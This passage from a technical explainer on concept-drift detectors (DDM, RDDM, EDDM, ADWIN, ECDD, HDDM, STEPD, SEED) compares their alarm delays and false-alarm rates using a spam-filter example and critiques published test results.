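Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams with controlled drifts and 1,000 examples from each concept. In SINE1, for example, each input is a point in a square, points below a sine curve are positive, and the two classes swap at the drift. SINIRREL1 and SINIRREL2 are SINE1 and SINE2 with two irrelevant inputs added. The learning algorithms were a perceptron (which can draw only a straight boundary between classes), a neural network and a decision tree. The table gives the final error rates without and with DDM.

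| Stream | Decision tree | Neural network | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINE1 | 0.490 → 0.081 | 0.489 → 0.019 | 0.126 → 0.115 |
| SINE2 | 0.477 → 0.100 | 0.492 → 0.118 | 0.271 → 0.262 |
| SINIRREL1 | 0.483 → 0.088 | 0.479 → 0.068 | 0.159 → 0.139 |
| SINIRREL2 | 0.485 → 0.084 | 0.477 → 0.059 | 0.281 → 0.281 |
| STAGGER | 0.265 → 0.016 | 0.351 → 0.002 | 0.048 → 0.029 |
| GAUSS | 0.380 → 0.144 | 0.395 → 0.150 | 0.384 → 0.386 |
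| MIXED | 0.491 → 0.465 | 0.240 → 0.065 | 0.100 → 0.111 |
| CIRCLES | 0.205 → 0.109 | 0.233 → 0.225 | 0.410 → 0.413 |

Most of the improvements for the neural network and the decision tree are very large, but the baseline is weak. Without DDM, the model learns from all the examples so far. In SINE1, half of those examples are labelled by the reverse of the rule used for the other half, so the neural network ends up at 0.489, about as good as random guessing. The results are good evidence that a learner should discard its old data after a complete reversal, but they don't show that DDM was needed for this, because the experiments didn't include a model trained only on the last few hundred examples.

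The streams also suit DDM unusually well. Each concept lasts only 1,000 examples, so the stable record never grows long enough to slow the alarm much, and a reversal of the classes is the largest drift possible. If a model's error rate jumped from 2% to 98% after 1,000 examples, DDM would raise the alarm after about 9 more, compared with 104 for the spam filter. The changes in CIRCLES are smaller, from one circle to an overlapping one, and DDM barely helped the neural network there.

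DDM helped the perceptron little, lowering its error rate by at most 0.020, and on three streams the error rate was slightly higher with DDM. Gama and colleagues nevertheless conclude that DDM is effective with all three algorithms. It seems more likely that the perceptron had mostly adapted by itself. Its error rate on SINE1 without DDM was 0.126, which would be impossible if it had kept its old boundary after the classes swapped. On GAUSS and CIRCLES it did badly with or without DDM, probably because a straight boundary fits those classes poorly.

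The second test used 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market of New South Wales, from May 1996 to December 1998. The task was to predict whether the price would be above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. Gama and colleagues held back the last day in one version and the last week in another, and trained a decision tree on different selections of the earlier records.

| Training data | Error on last day | Error on last week |
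|---|---|---|
| All earlier records | 0.187 | 0.235 |
| Last year only | 0.125 | 0.247 |
| Records DDM selected | 0.104 | 0.199 |
| Best selection in hindsight | 0.104 | 0.190 |

The last row comes from a search that repeatedly dropped the oldest week of data, trained a new tree and kept the lowest error on the test data. Nobody could do this in practice, because it uses the test data to choose the training data, but it shows roughly how well any choice of recent data could have done. DDM matched its error for the last day and came close for the last week, using only about the most recent 80 and 74 days of records.

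The one-day result rests on only 48 predictions, one for each half-hour. DDM's error rate of 0.104 is 5 errors, compared with 9 for training on all the data and 6 for the crude rule of training on the last year. One more mistake would have tied DDM with that rule. Over the week's 336 half-hours, DDM made 67 errors and training on all the data made 79. This is better evidence, but it covers a single week, and a gap of this size could be chance. Gama and colleagues also point out that nobody knows when drift occurred in these data, or whether it did, so the test cannot distinguish a correct alarm from a lucky one. Later critics have argued that the dataset is a poor test of drift detectors.

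The third test was for false alarms. The ADULT dataset contains census records from a single point in time, so its concept should be stable, and DDM never raised an alarm on it with a decision tree. Gama and colleagues present this as evidence that the method is robust to false alarms, but the evidence is weak. Even if one such dataset in five produced a false alarm, a test on a single dataset would have an 80% chance of producing none. The result is also weak evidence about very accurate classifiers. If the tree erred on 15% of records, for example, the chance of it making no errors on the first 30 would be below 1%.

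### RDDM

The Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM), which Roberto Barros and others published in 2017, is designed to detect drift faster than DDM after long stable periods. Barros, Santos and Barddal (2022), in *Evaluating k-NN in the Classification of Data Streams with Concept Drift*, describe two changes. RDDM discards the oldest results when a concept has lasted very long and recalculates the error rate, the standard deviation and the stored minimum from the recent ones. It also declares drift if a warning lasts too long, even if the error rate never reaches the drift level. In the defaults of CapyMOA, a Python library for data streams, a concept can grow to 40,000 examples before RDDM cuts it back to the last 7,000, and a warning can last 1,400 examples. The multipliers are 1.773 for the warning level and 2.258 for the drift level, instead of DDM's 2 and 3. By the same derivation as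 before, RDDM's delay for the spam filter would never exceed about 380 messages, while DDM's would reach about 3,000 after a million stable ones.

RDDM's speed comes with more false alarms. A chance warning late in a long concept can last long enough for RDDM to turn it into an alarm, because 1,400 more examples hardly change an average over 10,000. Barros and colleagues acknowledge slight increases in false alarms and memory use, but report higher accuracy than DDM in most situations, particularly under gradual drift. RDDM has to keep thousands of recent results, whereas DDM needs to store only a few numbers (*McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, 2017).

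RDDM did less well in an independent test by Khan and Sadaoui, who compared it with four other detectors that monitor errors. With a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as data arrive), it had the lowest AUROC of the five on abrupt drift. They did not include DDM, so the test doesn't show whether RDDM improves on it. They also describe RDDM with multipliers of 2 and 3. If they ran it that way, their detector would have been about 60% slower to detect drift than CapyMOA's after the same stable record.

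## Detecting drift from the gaps between errors: the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM)

DDM reacts slowly after a long stable period and has particular trouble detecting slow drifts. Manuel Baena-García and five colleagues designed the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) in 2006 to detect such drifts sooner. EDDM monitors the number of examples between consecutive errors instead of the error rate.

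EDDM assumes that while the distribution stays the same, a model improves as it trains, so its errors come further apart (*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, 2017). If the errors start coming closer together, the concept has probably changed. The spam filter errs once every 10 messages on average before the newsletter drift and once every 3.3 messages after it. A few short gaps in a row should be noticeable before the overall error rate has clearly risen.

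### The steps

EDDM does nothing when a prediction is correct. At each error it does the following:

1. Count the examples since the previous error. This is the newest gap.
2. Update p', the mean of all gaps so far, and s', their standard deviation.
3. Compute p' + 2s'. If it is higher than ever before, store it as the maximum.
4. Otherwise, divide it by the stored maximum.
5. Once there have been 30 errors, signal a warning if this ratio is below 0.95 and drift if it is below 0.90.

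The warning and drift levels work as they do in DDM. Khan and Sadaoui add that the new model can train on examples that arrive after the alarm as well as those stored since the warning.

EDDM can react to virtual drift only when the drift raises the error rate. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) therefore slightly overstates the limitation when it warns that EDDM cannot detect virtual drift because it relies on the labels.

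The example in the documentation for scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM* simulates a classifier that stops making mistakes for a while, not the increase in the error rate described in a code comment. The code sets about 500 entries to 0, and the same page defines 1 as an error.

### Gaps and error rates carry the same information

The mean gap between errors, measured at the latest error, is always the reciprocal of DDM's running error rate. If the filter has made 100 errors and the last came at message 1,000, the 100 gaps add up to 1,000 and their mean is 10, while the running error rate is 100 / 1,000, or 0.10. A drift therefore cannot show up in the mean gap before it shows up in the running error rate.

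The standard deviation doesn't help either if the errors are independent, because their spacing is pure chance once the numbers of errors and messages are known. If errors come in bursts, the spacing does carry information, but bursts make the gaps more uneven, which raises s' and makes an alarm less likely.

The main difference between EDDM and DDM is the threshold. DDM's margin shrinks as the record grows, while EDDM always requires a 10% fall in p' + 2s'. For the spam filter, the gaps before the drift have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 9.5, so p' + 2s' is about 29. The warning level is 27.5 and the drift level is 26.1, a fall of 2.9. If errors then arrive at exactly the new rate, with gaps that vary as much as expected by chance, the delays are as follows.

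| Stable messages before the drift | EDDM warning after | EDDM alarm after | DDM alarm after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49 | 107 | 104 |
| 10,000 | 490 | 1,070 | 308 |
| 100,000 | 4,900 | 10,700 | 957 |

Errors made after the drift can lower the average gap between errors by a fixed percentage only once they make up a fixed share of all errors, so EDDM's delay grows in proportion to the length of the stable period. DDM's delay grows only with the square root of that length. The two detectors are about equally fast when drift begins after 1,000 stable messages, but EDDM is much slower after longer stable periods.

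EDDM's fixed margin helps it detect small drifts that follow a short stable period. If the error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.12 after 1,000 stable messages, EDDM would be expected to raise an alarm after about 1,300 more messages, while DDM would not be expected to raise one. After 10,000 stable messages, DDM would be expected to detect the same rise sooner, after about 4,800 more messages compared with about 13,000 for EDDM.

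These figures assume that EDDM reaches the drift without a false alarm, which it seldom does.

### Why false alarms are so common

Even when nothing changes, p' + 2s' moves around, because it is an estimate from a limited number of gaps. Its typical error comes from three sources. After n errors, and measured in units of s'²/n, the variance of the mean contributes 1. The variance of the standard deviation contributes 8, a large figure because gaps are very uneven: most are short and a few are very long. The remaining 4 comes from the fact that one long gap raises both the mean and the standard deviation. The total is 13, so the typical error is

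sqrt(13) × 9.5 / sqrt(n) ≈ 34 / sqrt(n)

An alarm needs a fall of 2.9, and the table compares that margin with the noise.

| Errors so far | Messages so far | Noise in p' + 2s' | Margin, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

DDM's margin is about two standard deviations however long the record is. EDDM's margin reaches that size only after about 560 errors, or 5,600 messages. Until then, an ordinary chance cluster of errors can trigger EDDM.

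A high value reached by chance can also cause a false alarm, because EDDM compares the current value of p' + 2s' with the highest so far. Suppose chance has put p' + 2s' at 35 after 30 errors, one standard deviation too high. The drift level is then 31.5, which is above the true value of 29, so the filter can trigger an alarm just by continuing to work normally. Any stored maximum above 32.2 has this effect. The chance of exceeding 32.2 is around one in five at the 30th error alone, and the maximum also covers many other moments.

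Implementations differ in when they start recording the maximum of p' + 2s'. *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* (2021) describes a maximum recorded after at least 30 errors. In *R/EDDM.R*, the EDDM code in the datadriftR package, the 30-error rule applies only to alarms, and the program starts recording the maximum at about the 30th example, when the spam filter has made only about three errors. Suppose the filter makes its first error at message 30 and its second at message 40. The mean gap is 20 and the standard deviation is 10, so the program stores 40 and sets the drift level at 36. If the next 29 gaps are typical, p' + 2s' is about 30 at the 31st error, and the program declares drift around message 330 because the early gaps were unusually long, even though the filter has not become less accurate.

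Frozen classifiers are particularly prone to this. A model that is still learning makes fewer and fewer errors, so the gaps between its errors keep growing and it keeps setting new maximums. A frozen model's gaps stay the same on average, so it sets a new maximum only by chance, and its gaps then tend to fall back toward the average.

A more accurate classifier has the same problem. At low error rates the standard deviation of the gaps is close to their mean, so the noise is about 1.2 / sqrt(n) of the statistic whatever the error rate. A filter that errs on 1% of messages raises the same number of false alarms per error as one that errs on 10%, spread over ten times as many messages.

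### How EDDM compares with DDM in tests

Two of EDDM's designers later took part in a test that measured these false alarms. Frías Blanco, del Campo Ávila and colleagues (2014), in *Aprendiendo con detección de cambio online*, generated artificial error streams in which the error rate changed 50 times, and repeated each experiment 50 times. They compared EDDM and DDM with a new detector of their own. These are the results when each error rate lasted for 1,000 bits (entries in the error stream).

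| Size of the change in error rate | False alarms per 1,000 bits, EDDM | False alarms per 1,000 bits, DDM | Mean delay in bits, EDDM | Mean delay in bits, DDM | Changes missed by DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.3 | 23 | 0.01 | 24 | 199 | 12.7% |
| 0.3–0.5 | 23 | 0.46 | 27 | 116 | 0.3% |
| 0.5–0.7 | 25 | 0.65 | 30 | 57 | 0.1% |
| 0.7–0.9 | 28 | 1.0 | 32 | 29 | 0.3% |

EDDM missed no changes and had short delays, but it raised 23 alarms per 1,000 bits. A timer that went off every 43 bits regardless of the data would raise alarms at the same rate, never miss a change, and have an average delay of about 22 bits. A detector that responds to the evidence should find bigger changes faster. DDM's delay fell from 199 bits to 29 as the changes got bigger, while EDDM's started at 24 bits and rose slightly.

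When each error rate lasted for 100,000 bits, EDDM's delays were still 24 to 31 bits, while DDM's were between 2,000 and 13,600. The calculation for the spam filter implies that EDDM should have been slower than DDM. The likely reason, according to Frías Blanco and colleagues, is that false alarms kept resetting EDDM's counters, so it never built up a long record. They conclude that EDDM is more susceptible to noise.

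EDDM would raise fewer false alarms on a useful classifier, because many of these streams had very high error rates. At a 70% error rate, 30 errors take only about 43 bits. The spam filter takes about 300 messages to make 30 errors, so EDDM cannot raise more than about three alarms per 1,000 messages. That is still a lot for a filter that may go months without a real drift.

False alarms matter only if they reduce accuracy, which Frías Blanco and colleagues also measured by connecting the detectors to learning algorithms. At a warning, the system began training a second classifier alongside the first, and at an alarm the second replaced the first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the three algorithms, naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) and a Hoeffding tree. The first three datasets are synthetic, with a new concept every 50,000 examples.

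| Data | Naive Bayes: no detector / DDM / EDDM | Hoeffding tree: no detector / DDM / EDDM |
|---|---|---|
| LED | 48.5 / 68.2 / 71.3 | 34.5 / 26.7 / 33.9 |
| AGRAWAL | 63.7 / 83.9 / 81.7 | 63.3 / 89.6 / 86.6 |
| STAGGER | 63.7 / 100 / 100 | 65.8 / 98.5 / 96.9 |
| Electricity prices | 76.8 / 84.8 / 85.7 | 74.2 / 71.5 / 62.8 |
| Spam | 87.0 / 84.1 / 87.9 | 72.9 / 79.9 / 79.6 |

With naive Bayes, EDDM did about as well as DDM, and slightly better on both real datasets. With the Hoeffding tree, it did worse than DDM on four of the five datasets, though the gap on spam was trivial. On electricity prices, the tree scored 11 points lower with EDDM than with no detector. This difference between the classifiers makes sense because naive Bayes learns from few examples, so replacing it needlessly does little harm, while a Hoeffding tree grows slowly and loses a lot each time it restarts.

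Small differences in this table mean little because accuracy varied widely within each run. The naive Bayes baselines on AGRAWAL and STAGGER match to two decimal places, as do their standard deviations, so one of them is probably a copying error.

These results also suggest why EDDM has a good reputation for gradual drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017) rates it above DDM, especially for slow gradual changes, and Khan and Sadaoui prefer it for gradual changes at a moderate pace. EDDM may do well here because a system that replaces its model every few hundred examples always has a fairly recent one, whether or not its alarms are correct. If so, retraining on a schedule would give the same benefit.

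### When an unreliable alarm is still useful

EDDM is a poor choice if an alarm immediately replaces a model that was expensive to train, but it can be reasonable if an alarm only starts a cheap step such as collecting more labels.

Suppose a company cannot afford to label all its mail, so staff label a random 1% and run EDDM on the resulting error stream. When EDDM raises an alarm, they label 200 new messages. They should find about 20 errors, give or take 4, if the error rate is still 10%, and about 60, give or take 6, if it has risen to 30%. Declaring drift at 40 or more errors would be wrong less than once in a thousand checks in either case. The messages have to be new because those that set off the alarm will contain more errors than usual even if nothing has changed.

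A false alarm then uses 200 labels, and the working filter stays in place. EDDM needs more than 300 labelled messages before it can raise its next alarm, so the checks add at most about two thirds to the labelling work. This arrangement works for large drifts such as the newsletters. To tell an error rate of 12% from one of 10%, the staff would need to label thousands of messages per check, and frequent alarms would add a lot of labelling work.

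*Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* makes almost no use of EDDM's alarm. It studies models that have few true labels and also train on some of their own predictions. One of its strategies controls this self-labelling with EDDM's ratio, used as a continuous signal between 1 and 0.9, and does not reset the classifier when the ratio reaches 0.9. Noise in the ratio therefore changes how the model trains for a while, but it can't cause a reset that discards what the model has learned.

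The wait for 30 errors limits all of these uses. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* calls it impractical for imbalanced data, in which one class is much rarer than the other. A fraud detector that errs on 0.5% of payments takes about 6,000 labelled payments to make 30 errors, and EDDM must wait for another 30 errors after every alarm. A drift that raises the error rate shortens the wait, but if fraud is rare, the fraud detector can miss most of it without making many more errors overall.

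## Detectors with a stated false-alarm rate: ADWIN and EWMA charts

An operator cannot tell from the thresholds of DDM and EDDM how often false alarms will occur. ADWIN and the EWMA control chart instead take a false-alarm rate as an input. In ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, the operator limits the chance of a false alarm at each example. In the EWMA chart of Ross and colleagues, the operator sets the average run length. Khan and Sadaoui included both among the 15 detectors they compared.

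### How ADWIN works

ADWIN keeps a window of recent results from the error stream. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks when the rate changes, so nobody has to choose its length. For each new result, ADWIN does the following:

1. Add the result to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, in every possible place, and compute the error rate of each part.
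3. If the two rates differ by more than a threshold at any split, signal a change. Drop results from the old end of the window until no split exceeds the threshold.

The threshold depends on the lengths of the two parts, n0 and n1, which add up to n. It also depends on δ, the operator's limit on false alarms. With m = 1 / (1/n0 + 1/n1), the original formula is

Hoeffding threshold = sqrt( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) )

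The name comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. Since m is smaller than the size of either part, a split that leaves only a few results on one side needs a very large difference between the two averages to raise an alarm. Each of the roughly n splits is another chance of a false alarm, so ADWIN divides δ among them, which puts the n inside the logarithm.

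Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so it has to allow for the noisiest one, an error rate of 50%. A filter that errs on 10% of messages is much less noisy. Bifet and Gavaldà therefore give a second formula for practical use, which includes σ², the variance of the results in the window:

variance threshold = sqrt( 2σ² × ln(2 ln(n)/δ) / m ) + 2 × ln(2 ln(n)/δ) / (3m)

The square-root term is a multiple of the standard deviation, much like DDM's margin. The added term makes the test stricter when one part is short, which serves the same purpose as DDM's 30-example minimum. This version divides δ by ln n instead of n because the tests at neighbouring splits are almost the same.

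Storing every result and testing every split would be slow, so the practical version of ADWIN groups older results into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps only a summary of each block. With up to five blocks of each size, 10,000 results fit into about 50 blocks, and ADWIN tests only the boundaries between them.

*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) gives ADWIN's rule with twice the Hoeffding threshold, so a program that followed this version would raise alarms much later than ADWIN does.

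### What the theorem promises

Theorem 3.1 of the 2007 paper makes two promises about ADWIN with the Hoeffding threshold. They apply at every step:

- False alarms: if the true error rate has been constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at this step is at most δ.
- Missed alarms: if the true error rates of the two parts differ by more than twice the threshold at some split, then with probability at least 1 − δ ADWIN shrinks the window to the newer part or less.

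Lu and colleagues summarise this as a bound of δ on both error rates, but the bound on missed alarms applies only to large differences. With δ = 0.002 and 1,000 stable messages before the newsletter drift, the threshold takes about 4,200 new messages to fall to half of the 0.2 rise. With 10,000 stable messages, it takes about 920. ADWIN usually raises its alarm much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

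ADWIN's δ is an upper bound on the probability of a false alarm at each step. Over 10,000 stable messages, a δ of 0.002 therefore allows an average of up to 10,000 × 0.002 = 20 false alarms. The real number should be far lower, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound and consecutive steps test almost the same data. In *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023), ADWIN and DDM raised the fewest false alarms on streams without drift.

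To guarantee at most a 1% chance of any false alarm in 10,000 messages, the operator would have to set δ to 0.000001. With the Hoeffding threshold, detecting the newsletter drift after 1,000 stable messages would then take about 390 messages instead of 226.

There is also a gap in the proof. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that it treats the window's length as fixed in advance, although the length depends on the data. They repair this by bounding the error of every possible stretch of a stream of T examples at once. They set δ to 1/T³ and use the threshold

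sqrt( ln(1/δ) / (2 × n0) ) + sqrt( ln(1/δ) / (2 × n1) )

The chance of any false alarm in the whole stream is then at most 2/T, or 0.0002 for 10,000 messages. Keeping the chance this low delays detection. If drift begins after 1,000 stable messages, the spam filter's alarm would take about 2,030 more messages.

Komiyama and colleagues also prove a bound on how well the window's average estimates the current error rate. If the true rate jumps M times in T steps, the expected distance between the average and the true rate, summed over all steps, grows no faster than sqrt(M × T), apart from logarithmic factors. This holds however small the jumps are. When ADWIN misses a jump, the old and new rates must be close together, so the old results left in the window distort the average only a little.

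Most operators use the variance threshold, which neither proof covers, so the false-alarm rate they set has a sound argument behind it but is not strictly guaranteed.

### ADWIN on the spam filter

Suppose again that errors arrive at exactly the old rate before the newsletter drift and exactly the new rate after it. With δ = 0.002, the number of messages between the drift and the alarm is as follows.

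| Stable messages before the drift | DDM | ADWIN, variance threshold | ADWIN, Hoeffding threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43 | no alarm expected | no alarm expected |
| 1,000 | 104 | 107 | 226 |
| 10,000 | 308 | 94 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 957 | 95 | 240 |

ADWIN with the variance threshold detects drift about as fast as DDM after 1,000 stable messages and more than three times as fast after 10,000. DDM keeps a single average, so a long record dilutes new errors, whereas ADWIN computes a separate error rate for the newer messages. A longer record only makes ADWIN's older rate more precise, which shortens the delay slightly until nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the new messages. After that, the delay slowly rises again because ADWIN must allow for more splits in a longer window.

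ADWIN does worse than DDM when the drift begins after only 100 stable messages. The error rate estimated from so few messages is so uncertain that a rise of 0.2 never passes the threshold on average, so an alarm depends on chance variation in the errors.

ADWIN can also be slower than DDM to detect small drifts. If the error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.12 after 10,000 stable messages, ADWIN needs about 10,400 more messages to detect the change and DDM needs about 4,800. After 100,000 stable messages, ADWIN is faster, needing about 5,100 messages compared with 10,700 for DDM.

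Real delays run slightly longer, because the stream-learning libraries River and MOA test for a change only every 32 examples by default.

ADWIN reacts to any difference in error rate between the older and newer parts of its window, including an improvement. A model that is still learning can set it off by getting better, so a retraining system connected to ADWIN should check that the error rate has risen before it replaces the model.

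The window may also still contain many old messages after an alarm. In the example with 1,000 stable messages, the difference only just exceeds the threshold at the alarm. Dropping the oldest block of 128 messages makes the older rate less certain, which raises the threshold just above 0.2, so ADWIN stops dropping blocks. The window then holds about 870 old messages and 107 new ones, so the newer side of the split that caused the alarm is a better training set for the new concept. Komiyama and colleagues' version avoids the problem by dropping the whole older part at once.

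### Abrupt and gradual change

Bifet and Gavaldà demonstrated ADWIN on two artificial streams. In one, the mean dropped abruptly from 0.8 to 0.4 at step 1,000. ADWIN's window grew by one result per step until the drop. About 10 steps later, ADWIN cut the window sharply, and the window then began to grow again.

Ten steps is surprisingly fast, because for a stream of 0s and 1s with δ = 0.002, the variance threshold implies a delay of about 46 steps. The demonstration may have used smoother values or a larger δ, or detected the change early by chance, so ten steps is not a realistic delay to expect on an error stream.

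In the gradual-change demonstration, the mean fell from 0.8 to 0.2 between steps 1,000 and 2,000. ADWIN first cut its window at about step 1,200, when the mean had fallen to about 0.68. The window stayed short, with some random variation, while the mean kept falling, and grew again once the mean settled.

The window stays shorter when the mean changes faster. If the mean moves by b per step, the window settles at a length roughly proportional to b^(−2/3), so a change that is eight times slower gives a window about four times longer. Bifet and Gavaldà show that this length is optimal up to a constant factor. A shorter window would make the average noisier, and a longer one would include more outdated results.

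### The EWMA chart

Ross and colleagues adapted a tool from industrial quality control, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart. They call their detector ECDD, for EWMA for Concept Drift Detection. It compares a recent average of the error stream with the long-run average. With X_t as the newest result (1 for an error), it computes at each message:

- p_t, the error rate over all messages so far
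- Z_t = (1 − λ) × Z_(t−1) + λ × X_t, the recent average
- σ_t = sqrt( p_t(1 − p_t) × λ/(2 − λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)) ), the standard deviation of Z_t while nothing changes

It raises an alarm if Z_t > p_t + L_t × σ_t, where L_t is the control limit.

λ sets how quickly older messages lose weight in the recent average. Ross and colleagues use 0.2, which gives the last ten messages 89% of the weight. In their tests, using 0.1 or 0.3 instead changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

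The control limit is what fixes the false-alarm rate. No simple formula links it to the average run length, so Ross and colleagues found it by simulation. For each of many error rates, they tried different limits on simulated streams until false alarms came at the desired average distance. They then fitted a curve through the results. For an average run length of 400, the curve is

L = 3.97 − 6.56p + 48.73p³ − 330.13p⁵ + 848.18p⁷

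The detector puts the current p_t into this curve at every message, so an operator can choose the same run length for any classifier without tuning. The alternatives that Ross and colleagues tested lack this property. For one of them, settings that gave an average run length of 600 on one artificial stream gave 285 on another.

For the spam filter, p is 0.10, so σ is 0.1 and L is 3.36. The alarm level is 0.10 + 3.36 × 0.1 = 0.436. Three errors in a row always push Z above this level, and so do some less regular clusters. After the newsletter drift, the alarm comes after roughly 20 messages on average, almost regardless of the length of the stable record. Without drift, there is a false alarm about every 400 messages. As this rate would suggest, *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* reports many false alarms from ECDD on streams without drift. Raising the alarm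 level makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones.

The curve for a run length of 1,000 in Ross and colleagues' table appears to contain a misprint. At an error rate of 0.10 it gives a limit of 1.91, lower than the 2.15 for a run length of 100. A longer run length requires a higher limit, so a program that used this curve would raise more false alarms than one set for a run length of 100.

ECDD's warning level uses half the control limit, which puts it at 0.268 for the spam filter. A single error lifts Z from its usual value of 0.10 to 0.28, so many ordinary errors start a warning that ends one message later. As with DDM, the system stores messages during a warning. Ross and colleagues say that storing fewer than ten examples is usually enough to help. In their tests, the stored examples changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

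### How ECDD did in tests

Ross and colleagues tested ECDD on artificial streams in which the two classes swapped after 50 or 200 examples, and repeated each test 10,000 times. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier that discarded all its data at each alarm.

| Stream | No detector | ECDD, run length 600 | ECDD, run length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAUSS, swap after 50 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
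| GAUSS, swap after 200 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| SINE, swap after 50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| SINE, swap after 200 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The improvement over no detector is large, but the baseline is very weak because the classes swap completely, as in the original tests of DDM. Ross and colleagues conclude that the false-alarm rate should match how often changes occur. Their results support this clearly for early swaps, where the shorter run length gained 2 to 4 points, but for late swaps the longer one won by at most a point. The figure of 600 may be an error, since they explain their two run lengths as twice the position of the swap, which would be 100 and 400.

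They also compared ECDD with two other detectors, and the three usually scored within a point or two of each other. ECDD did worse on a gradual version of SINE, in which the share of swapped labels rose from 0 to 1 over 100 examples. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, it scored 0.82 there, compared with 0.87 for a method that runs a second classifier trained only on recent data.

On the electricity prices that Gama and colleagues used for DDM, ECDD raised the linear classifier's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.86. The shortest run length, 100, worked best, though accuracy was only one percentage point lower with a run length of 1,000.

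### HDDM, STEPD and SEED

*Online and Non-Parametric Drift Detection Methods Based on Hoeffding's Bounds* (Frías-Blanco and colleagues, 2015) presents two versions of HDDM. HDDM-A records the point at which the running error rate looked best, as DDM does, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to test the difference between the average error rates before and after that point. At a confidence setting of 0.001, the spam filter's alarm would come about 95 messages after the drift if 1,000 stable messages preceded it, and about 88 if 10,000 did. HDDM-W uses weighted averages that favour recent results, and tests them with McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to weighted averages and other functions of independent values. Frías-Blanco and colleagues recommend the plain averages for abrupt drift and the weighted ones for gradual drift. According to the documentation for scikit-multiflow's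 *skmultiflow.drift_detection.HDDM_A*, it reacts by default to falls in the error rate as well as rises, so it needs the same check as ADWIN.

STEPD, introduced in Nishida and Yamauchi's *Detecting concept drift using statistical testing* (2007), compares accuracy on a short recent window, usually 30 results, with accuracy on all earlier results. It uses the test of equal proportions, a standard check of whether two percentages differ by more than chance. The test divides the difference, minus a small correction for short windows, by its standard deviation. After 1,000 stable messages from the spam filter, it takes at least 9 errors in the last 30 to raise an alarm at the usual significance level of 0.003. The filter averages 9 errors per 30 messages after the drift, so STEPD reacts quickly. However, a filter that still works also makes 9 or more errors in about 0.2% of such windows, and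 STEPD repeats its test at every message, so false alarms add up.

SEED follows ADWIN's approach but tests fewer splits. It groups the results into blocks of equal size and tests for change only at the boundaries between blocks. At each boundary it compares the average on the left with the average on the right, using Hoeffding's inequality with a correction for the number of tests. Chen, Koh and Riddle illustrate the blocks in *Proactive Drift Detection* with the error stream 0001 1000 1001 1011 0111. At the second boundary the error rate is 2/8 on the left and 8/12 on the right, but Hoeffding's inequality would not count even this large gap as significant with so few results. SEED also saves time by merging neighbouring blocks with similar averages, which removes the boundary between them. Chen and colleagues' version, ProSeed, predicts the next drift from the timing of earlier ones and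 keeps the boundaries near the predicted time.

### When errors are not independent

All of these detectors assume that errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the probability of the next. Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities, ECDD's simulated control limits and STEPD's test all depend on this assumption. If errors come in clusters, an average over 100 messages varies much more than it would with independent errors, and the stated false-alarm rate no longer holds.

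Suppose the filter's error rate is still 10%, but spam and newsletters arrive in batches of ten near-identical messages, and the filter gets each batch entirely right or entirely wrong. Each misclassified batch produces ten errors in a row, and three in a row are enough for ECDD to raise an alarm. Misclassified batches arrive about once every 100 messages, so the average run length drops from 400 to about 100.

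ADWIN also exceeds its stated false-alarm rate when errors come in batches. After 1,000 stable messages, about 107 new ones with an error rate of 30% are enough for an alarm. If errors are independent, a working filter has less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing that badly on those 107 messages. If errors come in batches, the 107 messages amount to about 11 separate outcomes, and the chance that at least four of the 11 are wrong is about 2%. That is ten times the δ of 0.002 that the operator chose, and it counts only one of the splits between old and new messages that ADWIN tests.

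An operator can check whether errors cluster by counting how often one error directly follows another. If the spam filter's errors are independent, about 10% of them should be directly followed by another error. If half of them are, and each result depends only on the one before, the variance of a long average is about 2.6 times what the detectors assume.

Sometimes the operator can restore independence by feeding the detector one value per batch, such as the share of the batch that the filter got wrong. ADWIN accepts any values between 0 and 1, so it needs no changes. The alarm takes longer, though, because each batch holds only as much information as one independent message. After 1,000 stable batches of 10 messages, ADWIN would need about 107 more batches, or 1,070 messages, to raise an alarm.

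Dependence also makes some test results hard to interpret. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* reports that on real streams with dependent examples, more alarms usually went with higher accuracy. The shortest run length that Ross and colleagues tried did well on the electricity prices, which they take as a sign that changes are frequent. The result could equally mean that neighbouring half-hours tend to have the same label. A classifier that restarts often and trains on the latest labels would then do well even if none of its alarms marked a real drift.

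## Setting the alarm threshold: false alarms against delay

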